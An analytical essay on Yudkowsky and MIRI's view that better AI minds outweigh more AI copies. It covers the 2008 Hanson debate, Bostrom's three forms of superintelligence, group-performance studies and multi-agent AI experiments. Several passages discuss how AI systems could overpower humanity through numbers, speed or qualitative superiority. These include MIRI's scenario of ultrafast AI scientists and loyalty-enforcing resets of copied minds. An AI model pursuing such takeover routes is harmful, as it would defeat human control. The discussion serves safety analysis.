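# Yudkowsky and MIRI on quality of intelligence versus number of AI copies

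## What Yudkowsky and MIRI claim, and the terms they use

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Nate Soares is MIRI's president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky has been making that case for almost two decades, according to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument.

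Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that on the tasks that decide a contest, extra minds of a given quality cannot replace a better mind. Yudkowsky makes this claim most directly in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where he set out much of his thinking about AI. He says a company far outdoes a single person on parallel tasks, which many people can do at once in separate pieces, but does little better than its best employee on tasks that cannot be divided. In his view, corporate strategy behaves "more like Go than like airplane design", and some problems "require one BIG brain". He argues that an AI could enlarge a single mind to solve such problems, whereas a company can only hire more people, who must communicate in words.

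Yudkowsky concedes that numbers can prevail in whole classes of work, including aircraft design. Such engineering can also decide a conflict, so his claim about quality of intelligence depends heavily on how much of what wins a conflict resembles Go.

### What they do not claim

Yudkowsky and MIRI both think copying and speed matter. The same Arbital page lists perfectly coordinated copies and much faster serial thinking (one step after another) among the advantages an AI could have over a company. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe possible minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. They write that all of this comes before any improvement in the quality of the thinking.

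They also write that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. This fits poorly with a strict priority for quality, because if speed alone might be enough, a better mind is only one of several routes to a decisive lead.

Their argument for extinction does not need a fast takeoff either. *Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI improves the design of AI, and the improved AI does the same. *Foom* is the debaters' word for one AI project rising very quickly to superintelligence in this way. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the colloquial form as "AI-go-FOOM". In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the book's supplement, he and Soares call such an episode "decently likely" but say they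 need only the premise that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, quickly or slowly.

A fast rise would leave less warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect *threshold effects*, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in the result. Their model is a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away if each releases slightly more than one, though the neutrons themselves are no different. They suspect that something similar separated humans from chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts at a third or a quarter of the size. They admit that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie, and they want early action for that reason.

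### Intelligence as prediction and steering

Saying that one mind is better than another requires a measure. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, and *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides that work into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome.

Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue, and its reward equals the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. If it reports a probability *q* for blue and 1 − *q* for everything else, its expected reward is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). This is highest at *q* = 1, where the forecaster feigns certainty and expects 0.8, compared with 0.68 for the honest report. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If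 the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability, the expected reward is 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.8, the honest report. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total is also the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground count as one question or two. Yudkowsky and Soares say no other rule has both properties. Because there is one good way to score forecasts and one reality to check them against, minds that start with the same information tend to converge on the same predictions as they improve.

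Steering has no such fixed point, because steerers can pursue different outcomes. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares base this on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their rough summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a "utility function", a measure of how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. Only the probabilities can be graded for accuracy. A better steerer is therefore one that more reliably achieves its goals, whatever they are.

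The definition is based only on results, whatever produces them, so it does not settle the dispute over numbers. The supplement's leading example of a strong predictor is the stock market, which is made up of many people, and its example of a strong steerer is Stockfish, a chess program. If many minds together predict and steer better than one good mind, they are more intelligent by this standard. Yudkowsky and MIRI therefore have to show that many minds together do not do better on the important tasks.

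Their definitions of superintelligence are similarly open. The 2025 book defines it as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of steering and prediction task. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its position, describes AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", specifically naming economic, scientific and military ones. Both definitions set a level of performance and, apart from the book's word "mind", leave open how many minds produce it.

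### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains them with everyday examples.

A *speed superintelligence* thinks as a human does but much faster. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together would find it only a little sooner than one would.

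A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or group. No present company reaches that level, but companies illustrate the idea. When someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee reacts no faster than any other person would. The company's intelligence lies in the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out.

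A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, and can therefore do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The difference is usually compared to the one between humans and other animals. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer from AISafety.info, gives the example of ten thousand average physicists, who even working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. This claim is uncertain because nobody can run the experiment.

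In Bostrom's terms, Yudkowsky claims that no collective of lesser minds can do everything a quality superintelligence can do. Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can do indirectly, because each could eventually build the others. A large enough collective of human-level minds, for example, might design a quality superintelligence. The advantage of quality is therefore partly a matter of time, and it decides a contest only if the contest ends before the other side catches up.

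The reading guide also ranks speed above numbers, because a collective needs divisible work and loses effort to communication. A comparable fast mind should therefore do at least as well at anything the collective can do. The guide considers one exception, a group's variety of knowledge and approaches, but sets it aside because one fast mind could take up different approaches at different times.

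### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky uses a concept he calls *relative efficiency* to answer the question of how much better a mind has to be before numbers stop helping against it. He and Soares explain the concept in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from the book's supplement.

Yudkowsky and MIRI begin with Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could start a game without one of his rooks and still beat most people. The handicap roughly measures the gap between two players. The wider the gap, the more pieces the stronger player must give up to make the game even. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* applies this idea to conflict with an AI, which might win despite a great material disadvantage. The comparison is limited because extra pieces help the weaker player, and enough of them will beat anyone, while Yudkowsky's claim is about extra players, who add no pieces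 and can only suggest moves.

When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the sensible reaction is to look for what one has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares say economists treat share prices with the same respect. In their example, an uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he liked playing *Super Mario Bros.*, but the people selling to him have heard of Mario too. If nobody in finance had known of the game and the shares had stood at a dollar, the first fund to find out would have bought them and pushed the price up until the knowledge was no longer worth anything. The price may still be wrong, but the uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

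They draw two definitions from these cases. Alice is *epistemically efficient* relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways her forecasts are wrong. She is *instrumentally efficient* relative to Bob if he cannot predict any of the ways her choices fall short of her goals. Neither requires perfection. A superintelligence could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly. But a person who expected its guess to be 10 percent too low, because hydrogen is so light, would be forgetting that the superintelligence could make the same correction.

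Efficiency is always relative to another agent. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish. He may well make losing moves against Stockfish, but most people could not find the better moves unaided.

A small edge in skill does not make an agent efficient. An opponent who is moderately better than you will usually win but will sometimes blunder, and you will sometimes be right to call it a blunder. An opponent is efficient relative to you only when the gap is so wide that a move which looks bad to you makes you doubt your own analysis. More observers are useful against a slightly stronger opponent, since one of them may catch a mistake the others missed, but they can find no mistake by an opponent that is efficient relative to each of them and to the group as a whole. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky reserves the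 word "efficient" without qualification for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and calls such an agent "almost surely superintelligent".

One commenter on that Arbital page questioned whether so demanding a standard is relevant to the danger, arguing that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, so efficiency is sufficient for many things of interest but necessary for almost none. The reply was that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but that it is a plausible result of enough cognitive power and a short answer to people who expect an AI to overlook something they can see. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Efficiency explains why a crowd would be helpless against a mind far above it, but it does not show that an AI has to be that far above people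 to defeat them.

### Whether many human-level AIs are already the danger

MIRI's account of how an AI could win starts with numbers and speed. As a "minimum floor", MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. It expects an AI to also think better than those scientists. If the floor is already enough to win, better thinking makes the win more certain but isn't necessary for it.

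An employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, made a version of this point in *The IABIED statement is not literally true*. The essay first considers billions of brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. If they were copied from a few capable and cooperative people and each ran at a hundred times normal speed, the essay argues, they would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military capacity. If developers can build AIs about as able and cooperative as those people, billions of instances (running copies of one model) could do the same. The author concludes that such a collective meets the book's definition of superintelligence, although no member is smarter than a clever human, and that with precautions it would probably not kill everyone.

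The author concedes that developers would probably not stop there and would go on to build faster, smarter and more unified minds. A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would see the danger in that next step. They would respond, the commenter suggested, that a civilisation of human-level AIs differs in many ways from a single such AI, and that it might itself create a far more powerful AI with the wrong goals, as humans now seem likely to do.

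If large numbers of human-level AIs are enough to overpower humanity, the danger may begin when a company buys the hardware to run billions of copies. Tests on a single copy at ordinary speed would examine a system that could not have taken over anyway. If a takeover requires a qualitatively smarter AI, there may be a period when people can put many human-level AIs to work on making that AI safe. MIRI has little faith in such a period, and calls it unsound to plan on aligning a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs.

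## Better brains or more brains: the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and adds a transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Their stated subject was whether a single AI project could "foom", or rapidly become far more capable, while the rest of the world stood still. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson thought the chance was small but deserved some people's attention. They differed because Yudkowsky thought a mind's power comes from its design, while Hanson thought it comes from what many minds have learned and shared.

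### Evolution, brains and culture

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce a working vehicle, so a process that reliably produces cars must be optimising a great deal. Natural selection and human thought are both optimisation processes, but selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

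Before humans, brains added little to this history. A beaver builds dams but can't work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans could make a very wide range of things, and what they made grew more complex over time because they passed on skills through language and writing.

Yudkowsky ranks culture well below the brain. He says writing and science changed the course of history but left the brain as it was, and that the first farmers had the same prefrontal cortex as people today. He also suggests that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little. Still, his own account gives culture more credit than this ranking does, because accumulation, the second of the two abilities he says set human brains apart, belongs to people working across generations and not to any single brain.

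### A modest change with a vast effect

*Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life on Earth but have never seen an intelligence. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genes with early humans and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could give back would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it. When the sceptic asks why such a small difference matters so much, the believer offers several guesses, such as childhood learning that compounds over time, and admits that the reasons are hard to untangle.

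In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times. In 2011 he used brain size to argue that greater numbers don't make up for smaller brains. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, he said, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, and neither could a billion squirrels. On this view, enlarging one brain and wiring in the new tissue increases intelligence far more than letting two brains of fixed size talk to each other.

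The comparison with four chimpanzees can't show how much of the human advantage came from brain size. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in wiring and in having language, and Yudkowsky attributes the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements". He thinks one improvement made the next more useful, so that our ancestors "fell up the stairs". The comparison therefore shows that these changes together achieved more than a fourfold increase in numbers.

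He also doubted that farming increased useful thought as much as it increased the human population, which grew about a hundredfold. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. This is plausible, but farming communities could support such specialists only because many other people grew the food.

### A mind that redesigns itself

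Yudkowsky argues that every optimiser until now has worked with a fixed design. Evolution rarely changes how evolution works, and scientists do not rewire their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove that limit, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

The uranium pile that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain threshold effects already appears in Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, as the reactor Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. Each fission caused only 1.0006 further fissions on average, but the reaction doubled every two minutes, growing roughly 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes Fermi let it run.

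Yudkowsky's simplest model is a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After thirty years, an owner who spends the interest has received $300 and still has the bond, while an owner who reinvests every payment in more of the same bonds has about $1,745. In his notation, the first case is *y* = *f*(*t*), where output depends only on time, and the second is d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where output feeds its own growth. With constant returns, the second equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially.

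The outcome depends on whether each round of reinvestment yields as high a return as the last. Replacing *y* on the right with *y*ᵃ, so that d*y*/d*t* = *my*ᵃ, shows how much it depends on this. If *m* is 0.1 and *y* starts at 1, growth begins at 10 percent a year for every value of *a*.

| Returns to reinvestment | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (*a* = 0.5) | 2.25 | 3.8 | 9 |
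| Constant (*a* = 1) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 55 |
| Increasing (*a* = 1.5) | 4 | 400 | Infinite at year 20 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, and Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe an actual self-improving AI. But he concluded that self-improvement should either stall or explode, and that a gradual rise would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". The table does not support this. In this model, steady exponential growth needs *a* to equal exactly 1, but any value between 0 and 1 also gives a gradual rise, which continues indefinitely while its percentage growth rate falls.

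Yudkowsky's evidence that returns do not diminish comes from human evolution. He says that selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Hanson wrote that he did not yet understand this argument. Yudkowsky also allows that selection on brains may have become stronger in the last few million years, which weakens his argument. If it did, progress could have kept its pace even as each improvement became harder to find.

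### Returns on size, speed and numbers

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the ebook reprints. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how far an AI can turn more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into the mental work that produces larger, faster or better-designed minds. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he said he hoped its open problems would inspire further work by economists.

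Yudkowsky's main evidence about size is again the ape brain. On speed, he told the 2011 audience that his laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and his brain at about two hundred. A mind sped up a million times would live through a year in 31 seconds. He said the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours at that rate, but the correct figure is about 21. Clock rates are a weak guide to speed of thought, because a processor does very little in one cycle. Hanson pointed out that fast computers had been around for decades without transforming economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that they had been running spreadsheets. That is a fair reply, but it means the speed advantage depends on first having a program that thinks.

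Yudkowsky estimated that adding more brains helps much less than improving them. He said in 2011 that six billion people are not six billion times as smart as one, and that hiring twice as many researchers produces twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. He cited no study for this. In a 2008 post on evolution, he guessed that the speed of selection might rise with the logarithm of population, up to a limit, so that growing from ten thousand animals to a million would increase it by only half. He said he was "eyeballing" the relation, and he did not extend it to scientists.

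Hanson measured ability as the total capacity to get things done, as economic output does, so each additional person adds to the total. He reasoned that if the world holds about ten billion people, an AI able to take it over must be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. Yudkowsky does not think a crowd's ability grows in proportion to its size, so his AI would need to improve far less to take over. This difference explains much of their disagreement over foom.

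### Hanson's case for content and sharing

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's ranking against economic history. He saw three great jumps in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his estimate in 2011, each made the economy grow a hundred or more times faster. Farming and industry involved no new kind of brain, so if brain design mattered most, the first jump should have been by far the largest, but Hanson thought the three were similar in size. He attributed farming to accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, and industry to networks of specialists that only a large, dense economy could support.

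Yudkowsky replied that growth figures count people and goods, while he wanted to measure how fast new knowledge and designs appear. The two don't always rise together. For example, wolves that hunt 20 percent better but burn 10 percent more energy may end up fewer in number. This is a reasonable objection to Hanson's measure, but Yudkowsky had no historical data for his own measure, and Hanson asked how he could be confident without any.

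Hanson called what a mind knows its *content* and its basic design its *architecture*. He thought a mind's abilities came mostly from its content. He compared minds to New York, where land in and around the city was worth an estimated $28 trillion in 2006. Nobody fully understands why the city works so well, and a new city in the desert with a better street plan would not draw people away from it, because New York's value lies in thousands of details and in the people already there. If someone improved the design of the human brain and left a group of the new humans alone in a forest, he said, present-day people would still outcompete them.

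In Hanson's argument, large numbers matter because they produce and spread improvements. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, and rivals copy what works. Hanson said that early farmers spread about half by taking over land and half through neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees partly because chimpanzees could not copy them. An isolated AI project would give up these gains and would need a huge advantage to make up for the loss.

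Yudkowsky thought AIs might have that advantage. People share a brain design, he said, so we can learn little about what a different design could do by comparing one person with another. He also expected that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade knowledge, and that people couldn't use an AI's improvements at all, since nobody can install a better cortex. Hanson expected commercial pressure to produce common standards, as it had for cars and their suppliers.

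### An economy of copied minds

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson described how human-level minds could transform the world without any improvement in their design. Once the cost of attempting a brain emulation fell below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, even with a 1 percent chance of success. He doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead. The winner's engineers would then cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small savings, and start selling the emulation's labour once it cost far less than human wages. Owners could make as many workers as they had hardware for. Competition would push the workers' pay towards subsistence, and the whole economy would settle into much faster growth.

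Yudkowsky called this "more of the same but faster" and denied that it was an intelligence explosion. He also doubted that engineers could make emulations a thousand times cheaper without learning enough to make them smarter.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought Hanson had underestimated how much copies could help whoever had them first. He let *s* be the researcher-years spent on improving emulations, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware could run. Research then accumulates at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* does. If a discovery doubles *e* from one to two, a project with a thousand units of hardware gains a thousand researchers, while one with a million units gains a million. Shulman expected a leading government to supply the hardware and copy people it trusted, regularly resetting the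 copies to saved states to keep them loyal.

Hanson answered that rivals could invest in research too, and that copies would quarrel as twins do. By 2011 he conceded that emulation has a sharp threshold, because a nearly correct copy of a brain does nothing useful and a correct one works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when someone crossed that threshold, the first group could run many fast copies and might gain a dangerous lead. He thought this relatively unlikely, but it was the route to sudden dominance he found most credible, and it depended on the number and speed of ordinary minds.

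### Whether culture explains the human lead

Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to humans' ability to pass on what they learned. He said chimpanzees lacked the social skills for this, and could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who grew up in a language laboratory. (He called Kanzi a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo.) Kanzi picked up much of what the researchers were trying to teach his mother, but he did not become a scientist. This is good evidence that an ape's brain, and not only its social environment, limits how much human culture it can absorb.

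Human progress is weaker evidence that the brain was enough by itself. Yudkowsky says that human intelligence has been roughly constant for the last ten thousand years, from the first farms to the Moon landings. If so, better brains can't explain why later people achieved so much more than the first farmers. Most of that gain must have come from accumulated knowledge and the growing number of people adding to it.

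The two explanations fit together if the change in the brain allowed culture to accumulate. In that case, Yudkowsky is right that no number of chimpanzees would have been enough, and Hanson is right that most of humanity's later power came from culture. But this reading weakens the ape-to-human case as evidence for quality over numbers, because the crucial improvement made numbers useful. It also leaves open whether another such improvement exists. Hanson thought a foom would need many of them, while Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough.

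MIRI does not claim to know what the threshold was, and neither did Yudkowsky in 2008. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication valuable, or a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough at once. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AIs have had some knowledge of both from the start. This is a considerable concession, because if language was what separated humans from apes, AI has already benefited from it, and the human case gives no particular reason to expect a second jump.

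### What deep learning showed

Both men made predictions that can be checked against the later results of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2008 Hanson called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy". He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc hopeless, but he also mocked the plan of buying a supercomputer and running the best available neural networks on it. In 2011 he guessed that AI needed about ten more deep insights.

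In a 2017 post, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program, from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed earlier versions that had studied them, so centuries of accumulated human knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that he doubted this was the last one needed. His caution was reasonable because, unlike most work, Go allows a program unlimited practice with a clear result every time.

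Language models are harder to assign to either side. They use a general architecture that learns from raw text, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but that text was written by many people and contains what Hanson said an AI would have to inherit. The models also improved as they grew. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the largest went from about 1.5 billion adjustable values to an estimated 1.8 trillion in four years.

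Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had shifted his views a lot over deep learning. In a 2025 review of his book with Soares, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, accused him of not updating his views. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, disputed her reading in a published reply and argued that the book's case does not depend on a sudden leap. The record partly supports both Collier and Harms. Yudkowsky once expected that building a powerful AI would require new theory, but he and Soares now allow that a model three or four times larger might be enough. He has not changed his conclusion about what such an AI would do.

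## What adding more minds achieves, and why companies are not superintelligences

Yudkowsky did not tell Hanson how much smarter a large group is than one person. He comes closest to an answer in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, where he replies to people who call companies superintelligences. They often do so to suggest that AI will be no more dangerous than a company or that companies are the real threat.

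Yudkowsky's example of a parallel task is designing a passenger aircraft, which Boeing can do far better than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, and Yudkowsky doubts that the other employees would have added much. He thinks the world champion would have won.

The date matters because in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A company can therefore overcome the limits of its staff if it has time to build a better player, which is the indirect route Bostrom described. Yudkowsky's example covers only what a group can do by working out the moves itself.

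Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people's abilities don't simply add up. A thousand people don't think a thousand times as fast as one, so a company is no faster than its own employees at a serial task. Talk also carries far less information than the connections inside a single brain. Nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic skill into plans that no individual could see how to improve. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, and he says crude attempts at something similar tend to end in bureaucracy.

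### Why company strategy resembles Go

Engineers can divide an aircraft into wings, engines and controls, agree on how the parts must fit together, and test each one separately. In Go, the best move in one corner may depend on the rest of the board, so players can't each take a corner and combine their results.

Yudkowsky puts company strategy in the same class as Go because he thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive. People can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, so companies are not efficient relative to individual humans.

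Yudkowsky cites no data for this, and some of his examples suggest a different cause. Executives may pass up profits because they fear personal liability or are lazy about competing. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on future events, and he suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. He also says that if a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the legal risk would not receive all the benefit.

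These are problems of motive, and a group of minds that all wanted the same thing would not have them. Companies may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-coordinated group of AIs could do.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky also mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes the game in *Kasparov versus the World* (2007). Microsoft sponsored the game, which allowed 24 hours for each move. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Many were weak players, and on one turn 2.4 percent of the votes went to illegal moves.

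Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said that he often could not tell who was ahead and that he gained a decisive advantage only after move 51. He also said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career.

Microsoft had appointed four strong teenage players to advise the World team in public. Most of the experts ignored the team's online forum. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, collected the forum's best ideas and corresponded with grandmasters. She also published a tree of possible moves and replies, which saved others from studying lines that someone had already refuted. Her suggestion for move 10 led to a previously unknown position, and from then until move 50 the World always played the move she recommended.

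Kasparov's win fits Yudkowsky's view, since one exceptional player beat 50,000 others. The game is much weaker support for his claim that a group barely exceeds its best member. Nobody on the World team was as strong as Kasparov, and Nielsen says Kasparov would normally have beaten Krush easily. Yet the team kept the game in doubt for fifty moves, even though Kasparov could read much of their discussion. Chess analysis can evidently be divided in part, because different people can study different lines. The team also had a day per move to combine its work, and a group in a fast-moving conflict might not have that much time.

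Organisation seems to have mattered more than the number of voters. In an earlier game, the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a World team that was less well coordinated. The team that played Kasparov did well largely because Krush could follow everyone's analysis and choose between the lines. Kasparov said that he was really playing Krush's management team, but Krush rejected this and stressed other people's contributions. Both accounts are compatible with Yudkowsky's point about communication, since the team relied on how much analysis Krush could absorb.

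### The best of many

If a group can do no better than its best member, we can calculate how much it gains by adding people. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and we pick people at random. The table gives the best person's expected skill in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ from the average.

| Size of group | Expected skill of its best member |
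|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 above the mean |
| 10,000 | 3.9 above the mean |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 above the mean |

Making a group ten thousand times larger raises its best member's skill by only about 2.4 standard deviations. A better brain design that raised everyone's skill by three standard deviations would achieve more, because the best of a hundred improved minds would be about 5.5 standard deviations above the old average. The example is set up in Yudkowsky's favour because it ignores everything the other members contribute. It also assumes that the group can identify its best member.

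Identical copies of an AI lack the spread of talent found in a group of people, and differ only through chance variation between runs. That variation can still help when someone can recognise a correct answer. If each run independently has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof, a thousand runs have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and ten thousand runs are almost certain to succeed. But extra runs achieve nothing if the AI cannot come up with the necessary idea at all. Real copies also share blind spots, so their failures are less independent than this calculation assumes.

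### Groups that outperform their members

Groups can do more than rely on their best member. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, describes how members can teach each other, specialise and catch each other's mistakes. Their random errors also tend to cancel out when they average their estimates.

The survey covers seven studies, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In Gordon's 1924 study of judging weights, the average of a group's estimates was more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Shaw found in 1932 that groups of four solved more reasoning problems than individuals, partly because members rejected each other's wrong suggestions.

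Other results show limits to what adding people achieves. Nobody in Shaw's experiment solved the last two problems, alone or in a group. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of games like twenty questions, Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs.

These limits fit Yudkowsky's view, but a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues fits it less well. They found that a group's performance across different tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. The groups were small and their tasks were short, so the study is weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees.

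Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, gives organisation much more credit. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences because they can do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples is kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step.

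Much of Weyl's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about what "superintelligence" means. Weyl cares less about whether a system performs tasks as a human would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information by its own logic. A democracy might meet that standard. Yudkowsky and Soares require a superintelligence to be superior at almost everything, so being better at making cars would not be enough. Still, kaizen supports Hanson's argument that many small improvements by many people can add up to a large advantage.

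### Markets pool forecasts

At forecasting prices, many people with the right mechanism outperform nearly every individual, and Yudkowsky himself gives the stock market as an example. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares call the market's way of combining knowledge "incredibly, unbelievably powerful", and much better than a majority vote. Some people do beat the market, including friends of theirs who foresaw how it would react to the COVID lockdowns, but very few can do so reliably.

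Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that markets pool forecasts, not plans. A company's share price may be very hard to beat as a forecast while the company makes obvious mistakes. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey added that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market so that trading produces a thorium reactor design as good as any a person could propose. The commenter also noted that share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive. Many traders may have known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they had no way to profit by correcting it.

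The distinction is useful, but markets can still help with planning, because choosing well depends partly on forecasting what each option would lead to. A company could use a market to predict its share price under each of several plans, then adopt the most promising one. The commenter mentions this possibility and says that most companies don't try it. Somebody would still have to come up with the plans for the market to compare.

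### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can test AI more directly than they can test companies, because they can give the same model the same tasks alone and in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out tasks in several steps and used tools such as web search.

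Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step simply joined their answers together. In the second, they debated as equals. The third had a coordinator, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct discussion between agents. Each team used up to four agents based on the same model. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning, so that it had the same total allowance as a team.

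The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team differed from it.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
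| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks mostly had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The agents spent much of their allowance on messages to each other.

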